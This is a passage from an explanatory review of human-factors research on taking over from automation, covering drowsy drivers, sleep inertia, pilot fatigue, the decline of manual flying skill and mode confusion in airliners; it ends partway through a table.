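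The film could be part of the explanation. Everyone started it from the beginning, so people in the same group were probably watching much the same scene when the first request came. A gripping scene after 45 minutes could have made the 45-minute group harder to interrupt. Starting the film at a different point for each person would have removed this problem. Portron and colleagues conclude that the content of the task, and the driver's interest in it, may be critical.

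Naujoks and colleagues come closer to separating the two causes. They rated drowsiness just before the takeover and compared it with how well each driver responded. With supervised automation, drivers did worse if they were drowsier or found their phone activity more appealing. With the more automated system, neither factor made a detectable difference. A takeover request may have roused drowsy drivers enough to respond, whereas those with supervised automation had to notice the braking car for themselves.

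That result only moderately favours the case for warned takeovers. Drivers with the more automated system had already taken over when the car ahead braked, so they were better prepared. If the researchers divided the 64 participants evenly, only 32 people used each system, which is too few to rule out a modest effect of drowsiness. Participants also chose what to do on their phones, and a sleepy person might choose differently from an alert one.

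A 2019 experiment by Vogelpohl and colleagues, which Portron and colleagues summarise, compared people who drove for an hour with people who had slept less than five hours the night before. Signs of fatigue appeared sooner in automated driving than in manual driving. Some of the sleep-deprived drivers took longer to switch off the automation than those who had only had a long drive. An hour of automated driving may therefore impair takeovers less than a short night's sleep, though a driver can easily experience both.

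Together, these experiments provide stronger evidence for the dangers of drowsiness than for those of time away from the wheel, at least up to two hours. Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning rested and sleep-deprived people to short and long drives. Until someone does, there is little evidence for a limit such as "no more than 30 minutes of automation", which could be too long for a tired driver who is unfit within 10 minutes and too short for a rested one who would be fine after 90.

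Keeping drivers occupied may help them take over. Naujoks and colleagues found that, under supervised automation, people whose phone activity was more visually and mentally demanding took over better. Such activities could keep a driver awake, but they also distract from the road, which the driver is supposed to be watching. The benefit would be easier to use in a Level 3 car, where the driver doesn't have to watch the road while the automation is on.

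### Control after the takeover

A driver who quickly switches off the automation may still need much longer to drive normally again. In *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath tested 60 people aged 20 to 76 in a series of simulator takeovers at 120 km/h. Some drove manually, some monitored the automation, and others read or played Tetris on a tablet. The researchers recorded when each person looked at the road, touched the controls, switched off the automation, and checked a mirror and the speedometer.

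Among the most distracted drivers, 90% had looked at the road within 3 to 4 seconds, 90% had their hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals within 6 to 7 seconds, and 90% had switched off the automation within 7 to 8 seconds. But it took 12 to 15 seconds for 90% to look at a mirror and the speedometer. At 120 km/h, a car travels at least 130 metres between the time 90% of these drivers have switched off the automation and the time 90% have made those checks.

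Automation caused only part of this delay. Manual drivers who got a warning at the same moment also took several seconds to check, and the distracted drivers were up to 5 seconds slower than the manual drivers. A driver can also know something about the traffic without looking in a mirror, for instance because a car has just overtaken them. But changing lanes without checking is still risky, even for a driver who gripped the wheel promptly.

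Pressing a pedal is even weaker evidence that a driver has taken over safely. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus, 2024) describes an earlier study by the same researchers in which some drivers braked to take over and then did nothing else to prevent a collision.

Gruden and colleagues analysed 704 takeovers from two simulator experiments, with 58 participants in all, to find out how long control takes to settle. Participants played a puzzle game on a phone while the car drove through a town, and they got 5 seconds' notice before it handed over control. The researchers split the time after each takeover into short windows and treated a measure as settled once its average no longer differed significantly from that of any later window.

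Gaze settled in about 2 seconds and steering in about 8. Speed took 8 to 10 seconds because drivers slowed down and then accelerated again. Heart rate took more than 10 seconds. Skin conductance, which rises when stress makes people sweat, had not settled by the end of the period the researchers analysed. Gruden and colleagues suspect that people can drive reasonably well while still stressed, but might react worse if something else went wrong.

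These times show when drivers' behaviour stopped changing, but they may not have been driving as well as usual by then. A driver who kept wandering across the lane by the same amount would count as settled. The analysis also covered only a short period after the takeover and averaged all the drivers together, so it could miss a minority with lasting problems.

Such a minority may exist. Gruden and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, separate from the 2019 meta-analysis, in which about a quarter of drivers spent more than 10 seconds of every minute outside their lane. This continued for more than five minutes after the takeover.

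Other studies give settling times between these extremes. In 2014, Merat and colleagues found that drivers could take up to 40 seconds to regain stable control, and regained it sooner when they expected the takeover. Kim and colleagues asked people to say "stable" when they felt able to handle the car fully, and the averages in three experiments were 11.5, 22.7 and 28.7 seconds. People probably wait until they feel sure before they speak, so these times would be longer than those measured from steering. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a test on public roads in which all the drivers settled within 5 seconds, though no hazard followed the takeover.

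More notice seems to improve some parts of driving but not all of them. In *Getting the Driver back into the Loop*, Pampel, Large and colleagues put 16 people in a simulated motorway traffic jam while the car drove itself at 40 mph (64 km/h). The car then handed over control after either 5 or 50 seconds' notice, and nobody could take control earlier. The jam had cleared by then, so drivers needed to speed up. With 50 seconds' notice they did so sooner, and averaged 63.9 mph over the next minute, compared with 60.7 mph after 5 seconds' notice.

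Their position in the lane, however, took up to 25 seconds to settle if they had 5 seconds' notice and had not been playing Tetris. Those who had been playing showed no such unsteadiness. Pampel and colleagues suggest that the game may have kept people more alert. Alternatively, people with nothing to do may have tried to take over early by turning the wheel, and still been turning it when the car handed over. If the second explanation is right, the unsteadiness came from a rule of the experiment that a real car would not have.

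Judging by the results of Kuehn and colleagues, many drivers could pass the attention check in UN Regulation No. 157 several seconds before they have looked at both a mirror and the speedometer. A car could keep warning drivers about vehicles in their blind spot during the first half-minute of manual driving, which would help even those who felt ready.

### Waking a sleeping driver

Sleep is the extreme case of drowsiness, and performance stays impaired for a time after waking, an effect called sleep inertia. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues, 2025) reports an evening simulator study of 24 people who had slept for about four hours the night before. On different days, they could nap for up to 20, 40 or 60 minutes with the seat tilted back to 45 degrees. The car then raised the seat, sounded a tone and asked them to take over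 within 30 seconds. They also did a 5-minute drive in which they stayed awake and listened to a podcast.

On average, people took 16.4 seconds to press the button that switched off the automation. They may have spent some of that time waiting for the seat to come upright. The standard deviation was 6.4 seconds, so roughly 85% of the takeovers would have lasted longer than 10 seconds if the times followed a normal or lognormal distribution. A car that waited only the 10-second minimum in UN Regulation No. 157 would therefore often begin its minimal-risk manoeuvre before a driver in this state had taken over.

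The takeover itself was easy, on a straight rural road with no other traffic, and people then drove manually through a town for 5 to 10 minutes. Their performance depended much more on how deeply they had been sleeping just before the takeover request than on how long they had been allowed to nap. The researchers used recordings of brain activity to identify sleep stages. People made more driving errors after waking from the second or third stage, which are deeper than the first, than when they were already awake at the request.

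People who woke from the lightest stage of sleep took longer to take over than those who were already awake, but Tomzig and colleagues did not report a similar rise in driving errors. For the deeper stages, the increase in takeover time was not statistically significant. Only 10 drives ended in the lightest stage, compared with 37 in the deeper ones, so this contrast may not be reliable.

People who woke from deeper sleep also still had more of the slow brain waves typical of sleep, yet their hearts beat about 10 times a minute faster in the first 30 seconds of manual driving. Tomzig and colleagues call this the "arousal paradox" and suspect that the faster heartbeat was a response to the stress of driving while half asleep. A camera or wristband that uses a fast pulse as a sign of alertness could therefore classify a half-asleep driver as alert.

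In the second half-minute after the takeover, the differences in brain activity and heart rate were no longer statistically significant. That doesn't mean people had fully recovered, because they still had to drive through the town, and the study mainly measured the body and brain. The researchers recommend that cars avoid waking anyone from deeper sleep for a takeover or, if they must, give the person enough time to recover before driving.

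Everyone in the experiment was short of sleep, and the researchers had asked them to nap. A driver who dozes off in a Level 3 car would be breaking the rules, and the car should detect it fairly quickly. The UN regulation allows the car up to 45 seconds to issue a takeover request, which is probably too short for most people to reach deeper sleep. Driver monitoring may therefore help more by catching sleep early than by checking whether someone has woken up properly. But the monitoring has to work every time, because a driver whose closed eyes go undetected for 20 minutes could face the hardest kind of takeover.

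### Sleepy pilots and smaller crews

Airline pilots are supposed to stay awake and monitor the aircraft except during planned rest, but many report struggling to. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' associations, commissioned a survey of fatigue in 2026. The survey received 7,198 responses to its central questions between 4 August and 7 September, according to EconoTimes' *European Pilot Survey Finds Fatigue Often Goes Unreported* (2026). The Brussels Times' *Three-quarters of European pilots report cockpit microsleeps, survey finds* (2026) said that 76% reported a microsleep, a few seconds of involuntary sleep, on duty in the previous month. More than half said they had flown when they felt too exhausted to do so safely.

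The 76% figure overstates how many pilots reported falling asleep. Leff (2026), in *Study Says 77% Of Airline Pilots Fall Asleep In The Cockpit*, notes that the question also covered pilots whose heads had nodded or who had fought to keep their eyes open. Pilots chose whether to answer the online survey, which the association had promoted, so tired pilots may have been more willing to take part. The association also has an interest in stricter limits on working hours. A similar survey in 2023 produced a figure of 75%, according to ETSC's *Survey raises concerns over commercial pilot fatigue in Europe* (2023). This suggests that the result is repeatable, but two self-selected samples could share the same bias.

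A monthly figure is also a poor guide to the risk of symptoms on any one flight. Suppose each pilot had 15 duty periods in four weeks and the same independent chance of symptoms in each. With a chance of about 9% per duty period, 77% of pilots would have symptoms at least once, but fewer than 1 in 100 would have them in five or more duty periods. In the survey, 19.6% of pilots at traditional network airlines and 34.1% at low-cost airlines reported five or more occurrences. Some may have had several on the same flight, but sleepiness still appears to be concentrated among particular pilots or schedules.

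Measurements during real flights support the idea that schedules matter. Leff describes a European study published in 2020 that followed 392 crew members with sleep diaries, activity monitors and sleepiness ratings. At the start of the descent, the estimated probability of high fatigue was 15% on daytime duties and 34% on night duties. Fatigue is a concern at this stage because pilots do much of their hand-flying around the landing. The comparison doesn't show whether automation made crews sleepier, because they relied on it both day and night.

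A planned nap can help pilots, but returning to work too soon afterwards is dangerous. European rules allow a pilot to sleep in the cockpit seat under set procedures while the other pilot flies, but American rules do not. In a 2024 field study that Leff mentions, pilots who had taken such a rest had better reaction times before the descent. Tomzig and colleagues cite guidelines that pilots should wait 15 to 20 minutes after a nap before resuming duty. They also cite a 2011 Air Canada incident that injured passengers, in which the first officer had gone back on duty less than a minute after waking. According to the incident report, the main cause was sleep inertia.

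The same delay matters for proposals to reduce the number of pilots in the cockpit. In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other rested. On today's long flights with extra crew, pilots also take turns to sleep, but two remain at the controls. A study published by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency in 2025 concluded that nobody could yet adequately show flights with one pilot resting to be as safe as those with two at the controls. The hazards it identified included sleep inertia, fatigue and the lack of a second pilot to check the flying pilot's actions.

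If the pilot flying alone fell ill, the resting pilot would have to wake, get to the controls and work out what was happening, whereas a second pilot who was already awake could take over at once. The aircraft might have to fly unattended for the 15 to 20 minutes that the guidelines allow for recovery from sleep. It can probably do that in smooth cruise with everything working. The situation would be much harder to handle if the emergency had also disconnected the autopilot, because the resting pilot would then have to fly by hand within seconds of waking.

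## What months and years of automation do to manual skill

A pilot who has to fly by hand within seconds of waking may have hardly used that skill for months. In several simulator studies of working airline pilots flying without the autopilot, those who seldom hand-fly an approach tend to be less precise, and some fall below the licence standard. Pilots seem to have more trouble navigating and finding faults without the computers than moving the controls.

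Most of these studies include an approach on the instrument landing system, which guides an aircraft to the runway by radio. Its localiser signal shows whether the aircraft is left or right of the runway's centreline, and its glide slope signal shows whether it is too high or too low. The cockpit display shows these deviations in dots, and the European licensing standard allows no more than one dot either way.

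### Confident pilots with low grades

Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, compared 30 US airline pilots' opinions of their own instrument flying with their performance in a simulator. The pilots flew a takeoff, an engine failure during takeoff, a holding pattern, an approach and a missed approach, in which the pilot breaks off the landing and climbs away. They flew on raw data, without autothrottle or a map display, and got no briefing beforehand. A check pilot graded each manoeuvre from 1 to 5, where 4 met the standard for an airline transport pilot's licence and 3 meant small deviations that the pilot promptly corrected.

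The average grade was below 4 for every manoeuvre, from a best of 3.2 for the takeoff to a worst of under 2.4 for the holding pattern. Aircraft fly this loop while waiting, and airline pilots rarely, if ever, fly it on raw data.

Before the test, all 30 pilots agreed that they could fly a takeoff with an engine failure, an approach and a missed approach on raw data, 53% of them strongly. Yet 79% also agreed that their basic instrument skills had declined over time. They seem to have underestimated how much. Most said they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet, but their answers don't show whether they used the flight director, which would have given them much less practice at reading the instruments.

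Low grades alone don't prove that the pilots had got worse. Gillen had no earlier grades for the same people on the same unbriefed tasks, and pilots who know what a licence check will include can prepare for it.

### Recent practice and career experience

If disuse is the cause, pilots who have flown by hand recently should do better than those who have not. Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, tested this with 66 Boeing 737 pilots from a British low-fare airline. They flew an approach through cloud in a crosswind, with one engine shut down and no autopilot, flight director or autothrottle. They could not see the runway at the height where they had to decide whether to land, so they had to fly a missed approach.

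An examiner rated 78% of the pilots' handling as desirable and 22% as tolerable, meaning safe enough but not an example to others. A second examiner independently rated 16 of the flights and disagreed with the first on only one. All the pilots were volunteers who had just passed their annual licence check, so they were probably flying better than usual.

The pilots had between 500 and 17,900 hours of commercial flying, and their total hours were unrelated to any measure of their performance. But those who had flown more approaches largely by hand in the month before the test held their airspeed more steadily. The average was three such approaches. The correlation was 0.44, so recent practice accounted for about a fifth of the variation in airspeed control between pilots with similar total hours.

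Ebbatson also analysed how the pilots moved the controls. Two pilots can keep to the same path with different amounts of effort, because one anticipates what the aircraft will do and makes small corrections while the other keeps making large ones. Pilots with more recent hand-flying made smaller inputs throughout the exercise. Pilots who had spent more of their careers on older, less automated aircraft also made smaller inputs, mainly in the missed approach, but they did not hold their course, height or speed any more accurately.

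Ebbatson concludes that practice in the past few weeks matters more than experience over a career, but the statistical support is weaker than it first appears. Of 74 measures, 12 showed a significant link with recent practice and 6 with career experience on less automated aircraft, when about 4 would be expected by chance in each case. But the published p-values match a one-sided test for recent practice and a stricter two-sided test for career experience. Under the stricter test, only 5 of the 12 would remain significant. One of those five is the link between recent practice and steadier airspeed, which is better evidence for Ebbatson's conclusion than the number of links.

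Airline pilots have some choice about when to switch off the autopilot, and some may hand-fly more often because they are already good at it. Practice and skill would then be linked even if a month without practice did little harm.

### Three landings a month or seventeen

Long-haul pilots have less choice, because they make so few landings. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared 27 captains of the long-haul Airbus A340 with 30 first officers on the short-haul A320, all from one major European airline. The researchers expected the two groups to differ as much as possible in manual skill.

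| Average for each group | Long-haul captains | Short-haul first officers |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 50.4 | 30.4 |
| Total flight hours | 15,020 | 3,374 |
| Years since flight school | 24.6 | 4.5 |
| Landings in the past 30 days | 3.4 | 16.6 |
| Exceeded the one-dot limit | 7 of 27 | 2 of 30 |

The researchers selected pilots at random, and the airline put the test on their work schedules. The only volunteers were two pilots who replaced captains who had called in sick. The session took place at night and simulated an early-morning arrival at Munich. After a missed approach, the autopilot and flight director stopped working, and the pilot had to fly the second approach and the landing on raw data.

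Seven of the 27 captains (26%) and two first officers (7%) strayed more than one dot from the localiser or the glide slope, which would have failed them in a licence test. With groups this small, a gap at least that wide would occur about 7% of the time even if both groups were equally likely to fail. The difference in precision is much less likely to be due to chance. A measure of deviation over the whole approach was about 2.5 times as large for captains as for first officers on the localiser, and 2.3 times as large on the glide slope, and chance is very unlikely to explain either gap.

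Besides recent landings, the captains differed from the first officers in several other ways. They were 20 years older and flew an aircraft more than four times as heavy. In their last two simulator sessions they had mainly practised command decisions, while the first officers had reportedly practised flying by hand. Haslbeck and colleagues doubt that age explains the result, citing a three-year study that found no strong decline in landing skills among experienced pilots. They accept, however, that they could not fully separate the effects of age and practice.

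A larger experiment, *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), dealt with part of this problem by comparing pilots of the same rank who did different kinds of flying. It tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a similar raw-data approach, grouping them by rank (captain or first officer) and by whether they flew long-haul or short-haul. Long-haul pilots flew less precisely, and this difference in the type of flying predicted precision better than any other factor. Recent practice was a stronger predictor than total hours, hours on the aircraft type or time since flight school.

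Rank is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, although long-haul pilots still fly different aircraft and keep different hours. The two experiments are also weaker evidence about automation than they seem, because a long flight has only one landing, however the crew fly the rest of it, and crew members share the landings. A captain with three landings a month would get little practice at approaches even in an aircraft without an autopilot.

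A 1995 experiment by Veillette, which Haslbeck and colleagues describe, addresses the question more directly. It compared airline pilots who were used to automated flight decks with pilots used to conventional ones. The pilots from automated aircraft strayed significantly further from the ideal flight path when they flew by hand. Like the later studies, it compared separate groups of people, who may have differed in other ways too.

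### Navigating and finding faults

The studies so far mostly measured whether pilots could hold a path. Casner and colleagues also tested whether pilots could work out where the path should go and notice when an instrument was wrong. They tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged 17,844 flight hours. Each spent about five hours in a simulator, flying into an airport that most of them had never used. A working 747 pilot played the copilot, who carried out any task they delegated but offered no advice and did not point out mistakes.

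The pilots flew an arrival with the autopilot on, then by hand with the flight director, then by hand on raw data. The researchers counted a target as missed when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude. Out of 96 speed and altitude targets in each condition, pilots missed 5 with the autopilot, 16 with the flight director and 12 on raw data, but these differences were not statistically significant. In the hand-flown approaches, they went fully off the localiser or glide slope scale 3 times in 64 opportunities, and each time they noticed quickly and broke off the approach. The missed approach was harder, and they missed 14 of its 64 speed targets.

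Only 2 of the 16 pilots said they practised raw-data flying even sometimes, so the skill had lasted despite little practice. Casner and colleagues call the decline "rustiness" and still recommend more practice.

The pilots then had to find their way with radio beacons instead of the flight management computer. Fifteen tuned the beacon correctly and 15 reached it, so they had not forgotten how to use the equipment. They had trouble later, when they had to keep track of their position and remember what came next. Four failed to start a descent to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart. Seven missed, by two nautical miles or more, the point where they should have broken off the approach, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading afterwards. Only one pilot made none of these errors.

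Without telling the pilots, the researchers turned off the system that warns of instrument failures and then introduced three faults. Almost every pilot said aloud that something was wrong, but many took no further steps.

| Fault | Noticed a problem | Cross-checked other instruments | Identified the fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow altimeter | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left their assigned altitude |
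| Wrong heading indicator | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their assigned heading |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

In the airspeed failure, 15 pilots followed the false reading until the stall warning went off, a sign that the wings were close to losing lift. Half of the pilots had at most 2 stall warnings before they solved the problem, and the other half had between 4 and 13. At the first warning, 14 pilots lowered the nose, but only 5 added power. Pilots who said their regular training included puzzling instrument readings did no better, possibly because that training covers only a few familiar failures.

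**Mind-wandering.** About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task, something else to do with the flight, or something unrelated. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight in 20.0% of probes with the autopilot on, 11.7% when they flew by hand with the flight director, and 6.9% when they flew by hand on raw data. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56) and had more stall warnings during the airspeed failure (correlation 0.76). Mind-wandering was not significantly linked to errors in hand-flying.

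Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their navigation skills if they follow what the computer is doing and lose them if they set it and think about something else. That would make monitoring a form of practice. But the study had only 16 pilots, so the true correlation between daydreaming and navigation errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The researchers also measured thoughts and errors in the same session, so a pilot who was tired that day could have both daydreamed more and navigated worse, whatever their habits on ordinary flights.

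The gap between hand-flying and navigation may also be narrower on real flights than it was in the simulator. A real copilot would probably have pointed out some of the missed descents and wrong headings, and the warning system would normally have identified a faulty altimeter. The scoring was also stricter for navigation, where a single lapse in reading a chart counted as an error, while a pilot flying by hand could be 250 feet off the assigned altitude without it counting as one.

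### Why the hand-flying results seem to disagree

Gillen's pilots fell below licence standard on average, while Casner and colleagues found hand-flying "largely intact". Much of the disagreement comes from where the researchers set the limit for acceptable flying and how they recruited their pilots.

| Study | Pilots | Limit | Result for hand-flying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillen | 30, during regular training | Grade of 4 out of 5 | All five averages below 4 |
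| Ebbatson | 66 volunteers, just after a licence check | Examiner's judgement | 22% only tolerable |
| Haslbeck and colleagues | 57, nearly all assigned | One dot | 26% of captains and 7% of first officers outside it |
| *Flying the Needles* | 126, selected at random | Average deviation | Long-haul pilots less precise |
| Casner and colleagues | 16 paid volunteers | Full scale, 10 knots or 300 feet | Few serious errors on approach |

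The same flying could be used as evidence that pilots are failing or that their skills last, depending on how a study scores it. Suppose a pilot drifts 1.2 dots off the glide slope and promptly corrects. Haslbeck and colleagues would count this as a failure because it exceeds one dot. Gillen's check pilot would probably give it a 3, which is below the licence standard. Casner and colleagues would record no error because the needle did not reach the end of its scale, which is at two dots on many displays.

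Studies that rely on volunteers probably overstate pilots' manual skill. Haslbeck and colleagues chose assigned pilots because they expected volunteers to be more skilled than average. The two studies that used volunteers, by Ebbatson and by Casner and colleagues, had more reassuring results than the others, but they also differed in many other ways.

In Gillen's study, the 12 pilots of large, mostly long-haul aircraft scored about as well as the 18 pilots of smaller ones, even though they made far fewer landings. The groups may have been too small to show a difference on a five-point scale. The large-aircraft pilots also had more experience of older aircraft, which Gillen thinks could have offset their lack of recent practice. The choice of tasks may also matter, because landing 17 times a month gives a pilot practice at approaches but not at raw-data holding patterns or engine failures,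 which neither group meets in ordinary flying.

These researchers either compared pilots who had different histories or measured pilots against a fixed standard, and inferred that skill had declined. None of them tested the same pilots before and after years of automation. Together, the results are good evidence that precision depends on recent practice, but they can't show how much precision an individual pilot loses in a year.

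The results fit the idea of separate abilities reasonably well, since pilots with little raw-data practice could usually hold a path but often lost track of the route. But the less practised pilots also seemed to lose fine control, which doesn't fit the claim that hand-eye skills barely fade and gives some support to Bainbridge's argument. A loss of precision that stays within one dot on a calm night could matter more when the pilot also has to diagnose a failure. The evidence gives less support to Bainbridge's concern that later generations will lack the skill altogether, since time on older aircraft was not linked to more accurate flying in Ebbatson's sample.

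### Pilots who stopped flying altogether

When airlines grounded much of their fleets in 2020, thousands of pilots had a long break from flying. Unlike pilots who keep flying with automation, they lost practice at using the automation as well as at hand-flying.

*Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), an FAA-funded study, compared eight pilots who were still current with eight who had not flown for 6 to 12 months and eight who had not flown for 12 to 24 months. All 24 flew a simulated trip from Phoenix to Los Angeles in an A320 or a Boeing 737, with no emergencies. Knowledge of the automation itself, such as how the flight management computer and autopilot work together, seemed to fade most. Pilots kept their knowledge of the normal speeds and altitudes for each part of a flight. Gathering information, combining it and making quick estimates also seemed more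 fragile than planning or communicating.

Half of the pilots had difficulty programming and checking a holding pattern in the computer, and those who were still current did no better than the others. The study had only four pilots per group on each aircraft type, so it could easily miss moderate effects, and individual differences could look like effects. Eleven of the pilots who had stopped flying came back for a second test five months later, a rare attempt to follow the same people over time.

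Practice may also affect pilots' decisions more than their handling of the aircraft. Wiggins, Yuris and Molesworth (2022), in *Recent experience and performance during a critical in-flight event*, gave less experienced pilots a simulated engine failure within gliding distance of another airfield. Those who had flown more recently were more likely to land there successfully, but they controlled the aircraft no better. Ebbatson, by contrast, found a link between recent practice and airspeed control. The results may differ because the two studies involved very different pilots and tasks.

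Records from real flights during the pandemic cover far more flying, but they are harder to interpret. *Investigating the impacts of COVID-19 on aviation safety* (2022) analysed recorder data from 123,140 flights by one international airline. The airline's software flags an event whenever a flight exceeds a set limit, for example by landing too far along the runway. The last column of the table is calculated from the published counts.

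| Period | Flights | Flagged events | Events per 10,000 flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 to January 2020 | 82,819 | 2,915 | 352 |
| February to September 2020 | 26,128 | 1,328 | 508 |
| October 2020 to May 2021 | 14,193 | 518 | 365 |

The rate of events rose by 44% when the number of flights fell sharply. The rate of events that could lead to an aircraft running off the runway rose more, from 164 to 255 per 10,000 flights. Pilots usually land by hand, so this increase could be a sign of lost manual skill.

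But the overall rate then fell almost to its earlier level, even though the airline was flying less than ever. If lack of practice were the whole explanation, the last eight months should have been at least as bad. Perhaps extra training helped, or the airline shared the remaining flights among fewer pilots, who each stayed in practice. The data don't include how often each pilot flew or who was at the controls during an event. The researchers also did not account for weather, and crews were dealing with new health procedures and disrupted schedules. The overall rate also combines fleets with different trends, since events on short-haul aircraft returned to normal while those on long-haul aircraft increased in the last period.

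*FDM Workshop* (2021), a discussion paper from the European aviation safety agency (EASA), warned that event rates become less reliable when there are fewer flights. It also expected lack of practice to increase events involving manual flying, cockpit routines and the use of automation. EASA's *Practical scenario SKILL DECAY Flight and Cabin Crew* (2021) listed nine abilities, from manual flying to teamwork, and assumed they would fade by different amounts in crews returning after 6 to 12 months or more away.

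Pilots' own reports also suggest a loss of skill, but there are few of them. Fortune (2021) described a study by Rajee Olaganathan of Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, who searched a US database of safety reports for incidents linked to a lack of proficiency. The search found one in the eight months before March 2020 and ten in the eight months after, all involving problems with landing. One pilot reported approaching the runway too high. Pilots choose whether to file these reports, and after months of warnings about rusty skills, they may have been quicker to blame a poor landing on lack of practice.

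None of this gives a reliable rate at which airline pilots lose their skills, although some authors have tried to calculate one. Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, uses a standard forgetting curve, in which skill after *t* months without practice is:

R(*t*) = R(0) × e^(−λ*t*)

Here R(0) is the starting level and λ sets how fast it falls. Leonidov bases the rate for cognitive skills on a 30% decline over four months, which he attributes to Casner and colleagues. At that rate, a pilot would drop to 80% of the starting level, the minimum he considers acceptable, in about two and a half months. But Casner and colleagues tested each pilot in a single day and reported no such decline. The curve may have the right shape, but a training schedule that used this rate would not be based on measured data.

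### Drivers who use automation for years

Whether drivers lose manual skill after months or years of using automation is an open question. Takeover experiments are too short to answer it. The airline studies cover periods closer to that length, but drivers use their skills very differently from pilots.

Most drivers with automation still get plenty of practice. For example, someone who drives 15,000 km a year and automates half of that, all on motorways, still drives 7,500 km by hand, spread over most weeks of the year. By comparison, the 737 pilots in Ebbatson's study averaged three hand-flown approaches a month. The driver in this example is unlikely to forget how to steer or brake.

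Drivers who use automation on motorways would lose practice at skills such as judging the speed of a car coming up behind at 130 km/h or changing lanes quickly without swerving. Those are the skills a motorway takeover is most likely to need. Gillen's pilots got their lowest grades on the manoeuvre they practised least, so driving around town may not maintain motorway skills. This is only an analogy, and confirming it would require a test of real drivers.

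Such a test would need to measure people before they got an automated car. Haslbeck and colleagues cite a 1991 experiment by Duncan, Williams and Brown, who tested people in a real car and concluded that experienced motorists can't be assumed to drive adequately just because they once learned to. If researchers tested only long-term users of automation and found poor technique, they might be seeing habits that many ordinary drivers share.

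A convincing study would test drivers when they got the car and again a year later, alongside similar drivers whose cars had no automation. It would have to measure ordinary motorway driving as well as takeovers, because drivers could get faster at answering a takeover request while getting worse at the driving that follows. Drivers in San Francisco's rush-hour traffic did take over faster as they gained experience with the system.

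New drivers may be more at risk than experienced ones. Casner and colleagues limit their reassuring result on hand-flying to pilots who had once mastered the skill, and warn that it may not hold if airlines cut back on basic training. The same caution applies to people who learn to drive in highly automated cars. A study of today's experienced drivers would not show how well these new drivers cope.

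## Whether people notice that they are needed

In most takeover experiments, drivers get a signal to act, and pilots in a hand-flying test know that the autopilot is off. In ordinary use, automation can fail or reach a limit without a signal. It can also work as its designers intended while the driver or pilot expects something else. Even a person with the skill to take over may then do nothing or act too late.

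People miss the need to act for different reasons. A driver looking at a phone may not see a stationary car. A pilot may see a change on the display but not understand what it means for the flight. A driver may also see the stationary car and understand that it is in the way, but not believe they need to act, because the automation has always braked before. An observer could easily confuse these failures because in each case the person doesn't touch the controls.

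### How mode confusion arises

Mode confusion, or misreading what the automation is doing, is a particular problem in airliners because the autopilot and autothrottle each have many modes. They can also change mode without any action by the pilot, such as when the aircraft reaches a target altitude.

Suppose a Boeing 747-400 is climbing towards 35,000 feet, the cruising altitude stored in its flight management computer, when a controller tells the crew to level off at 33,000. The pilot selects 33,000 on the mode control panel, a row of knobs and buttons below the windscreen. The autopilot levels the aircraft there, as the pilot intended. But the computer's plan still has the aircraft cruising at 35,000, so the autopilot is holding the selected altitude instead of following the plan.

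A small label at the top of the main flight display reads VNAV ALT (vertical navigation, altitude) instead of VNAV PTH (path), which would mean the aircraft was following the plan. Nothing else on the display shows the difference, because the altitude, speed and route are all correct for the rest of the cruise. When the aircraft reaches the top of descent, where it should start down, it stays level.

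At 480 knots, the aircraft covers 8 nautical miles a minute. An ordinary 3-degree descent loses about 320 feet per nautical mile, so every minute of delay leaves the aircraft about 2,500 feet further above its planned path. To prevent this, the pilot should have entered 33,000 feet in the computer as the new cruising altitude and checked that the label had changed to VNAV PTH.

Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) tested whether pilots would notice false mode labels on the display. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) described the set-up soon after the team had collected its data. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, all of whom flew only the 747-400, made a one-hour simulator flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. The researchers showed false labels at three points and used an eye tracker to record where the pilots looked throughout the flight.

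Mumaw and Billman report in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that only 4 of the 20 pilots made sure the aircraft was in VNAV PTH before the top of descent. Nine of the other 16 looked at the VNAV ALT label but did not act on it. The remaining seven apparently never looked at the label, so training pilots to look at it more often would have addressed at most 7 of the 16 failures. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and did not understand why.

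Over the whole flight, the pilots watched basic values such as speed and altitude much more than the mode labels. They often failed to check a mode they had selected or to notice when one changed automatically.

Eye tracking can't fully distinguish a failure to notice from a failure to understand. Mumaw and Billman point out that pilots may look at a display while thinking about a holiday or listening to the radio, so some of the nine pilots may have looked at the label without taking it in. But the researchers also tested the pilots' knowledge after the flight and found gaps in their understanding of the modes, so inattention is unlikely to explain every case.

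### What pilots knew about their own automation

An earlier experiment found such gaps. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, tested 20 airline pilots, one at a time, in a Boeing 737-300 trainer. Fourteen had used this kind of automation for about 1,000 hours on average, and six were just finishing their training on it. An instructor acted as the other pilot and as air traffic control during each one-hour flight. The researchers introduced faults and asked questions at quiet moments.

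Fewer than six pilots had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or flying a holding pattern. The pilots as a group did much worse when the researchers asked about unusual situations or what the automation would do next.

| Task | Pilots who gave a full answer |
|---|---|
| Abandon a takeoff at 40 knots with the autothrottle on | 4 of 20 |
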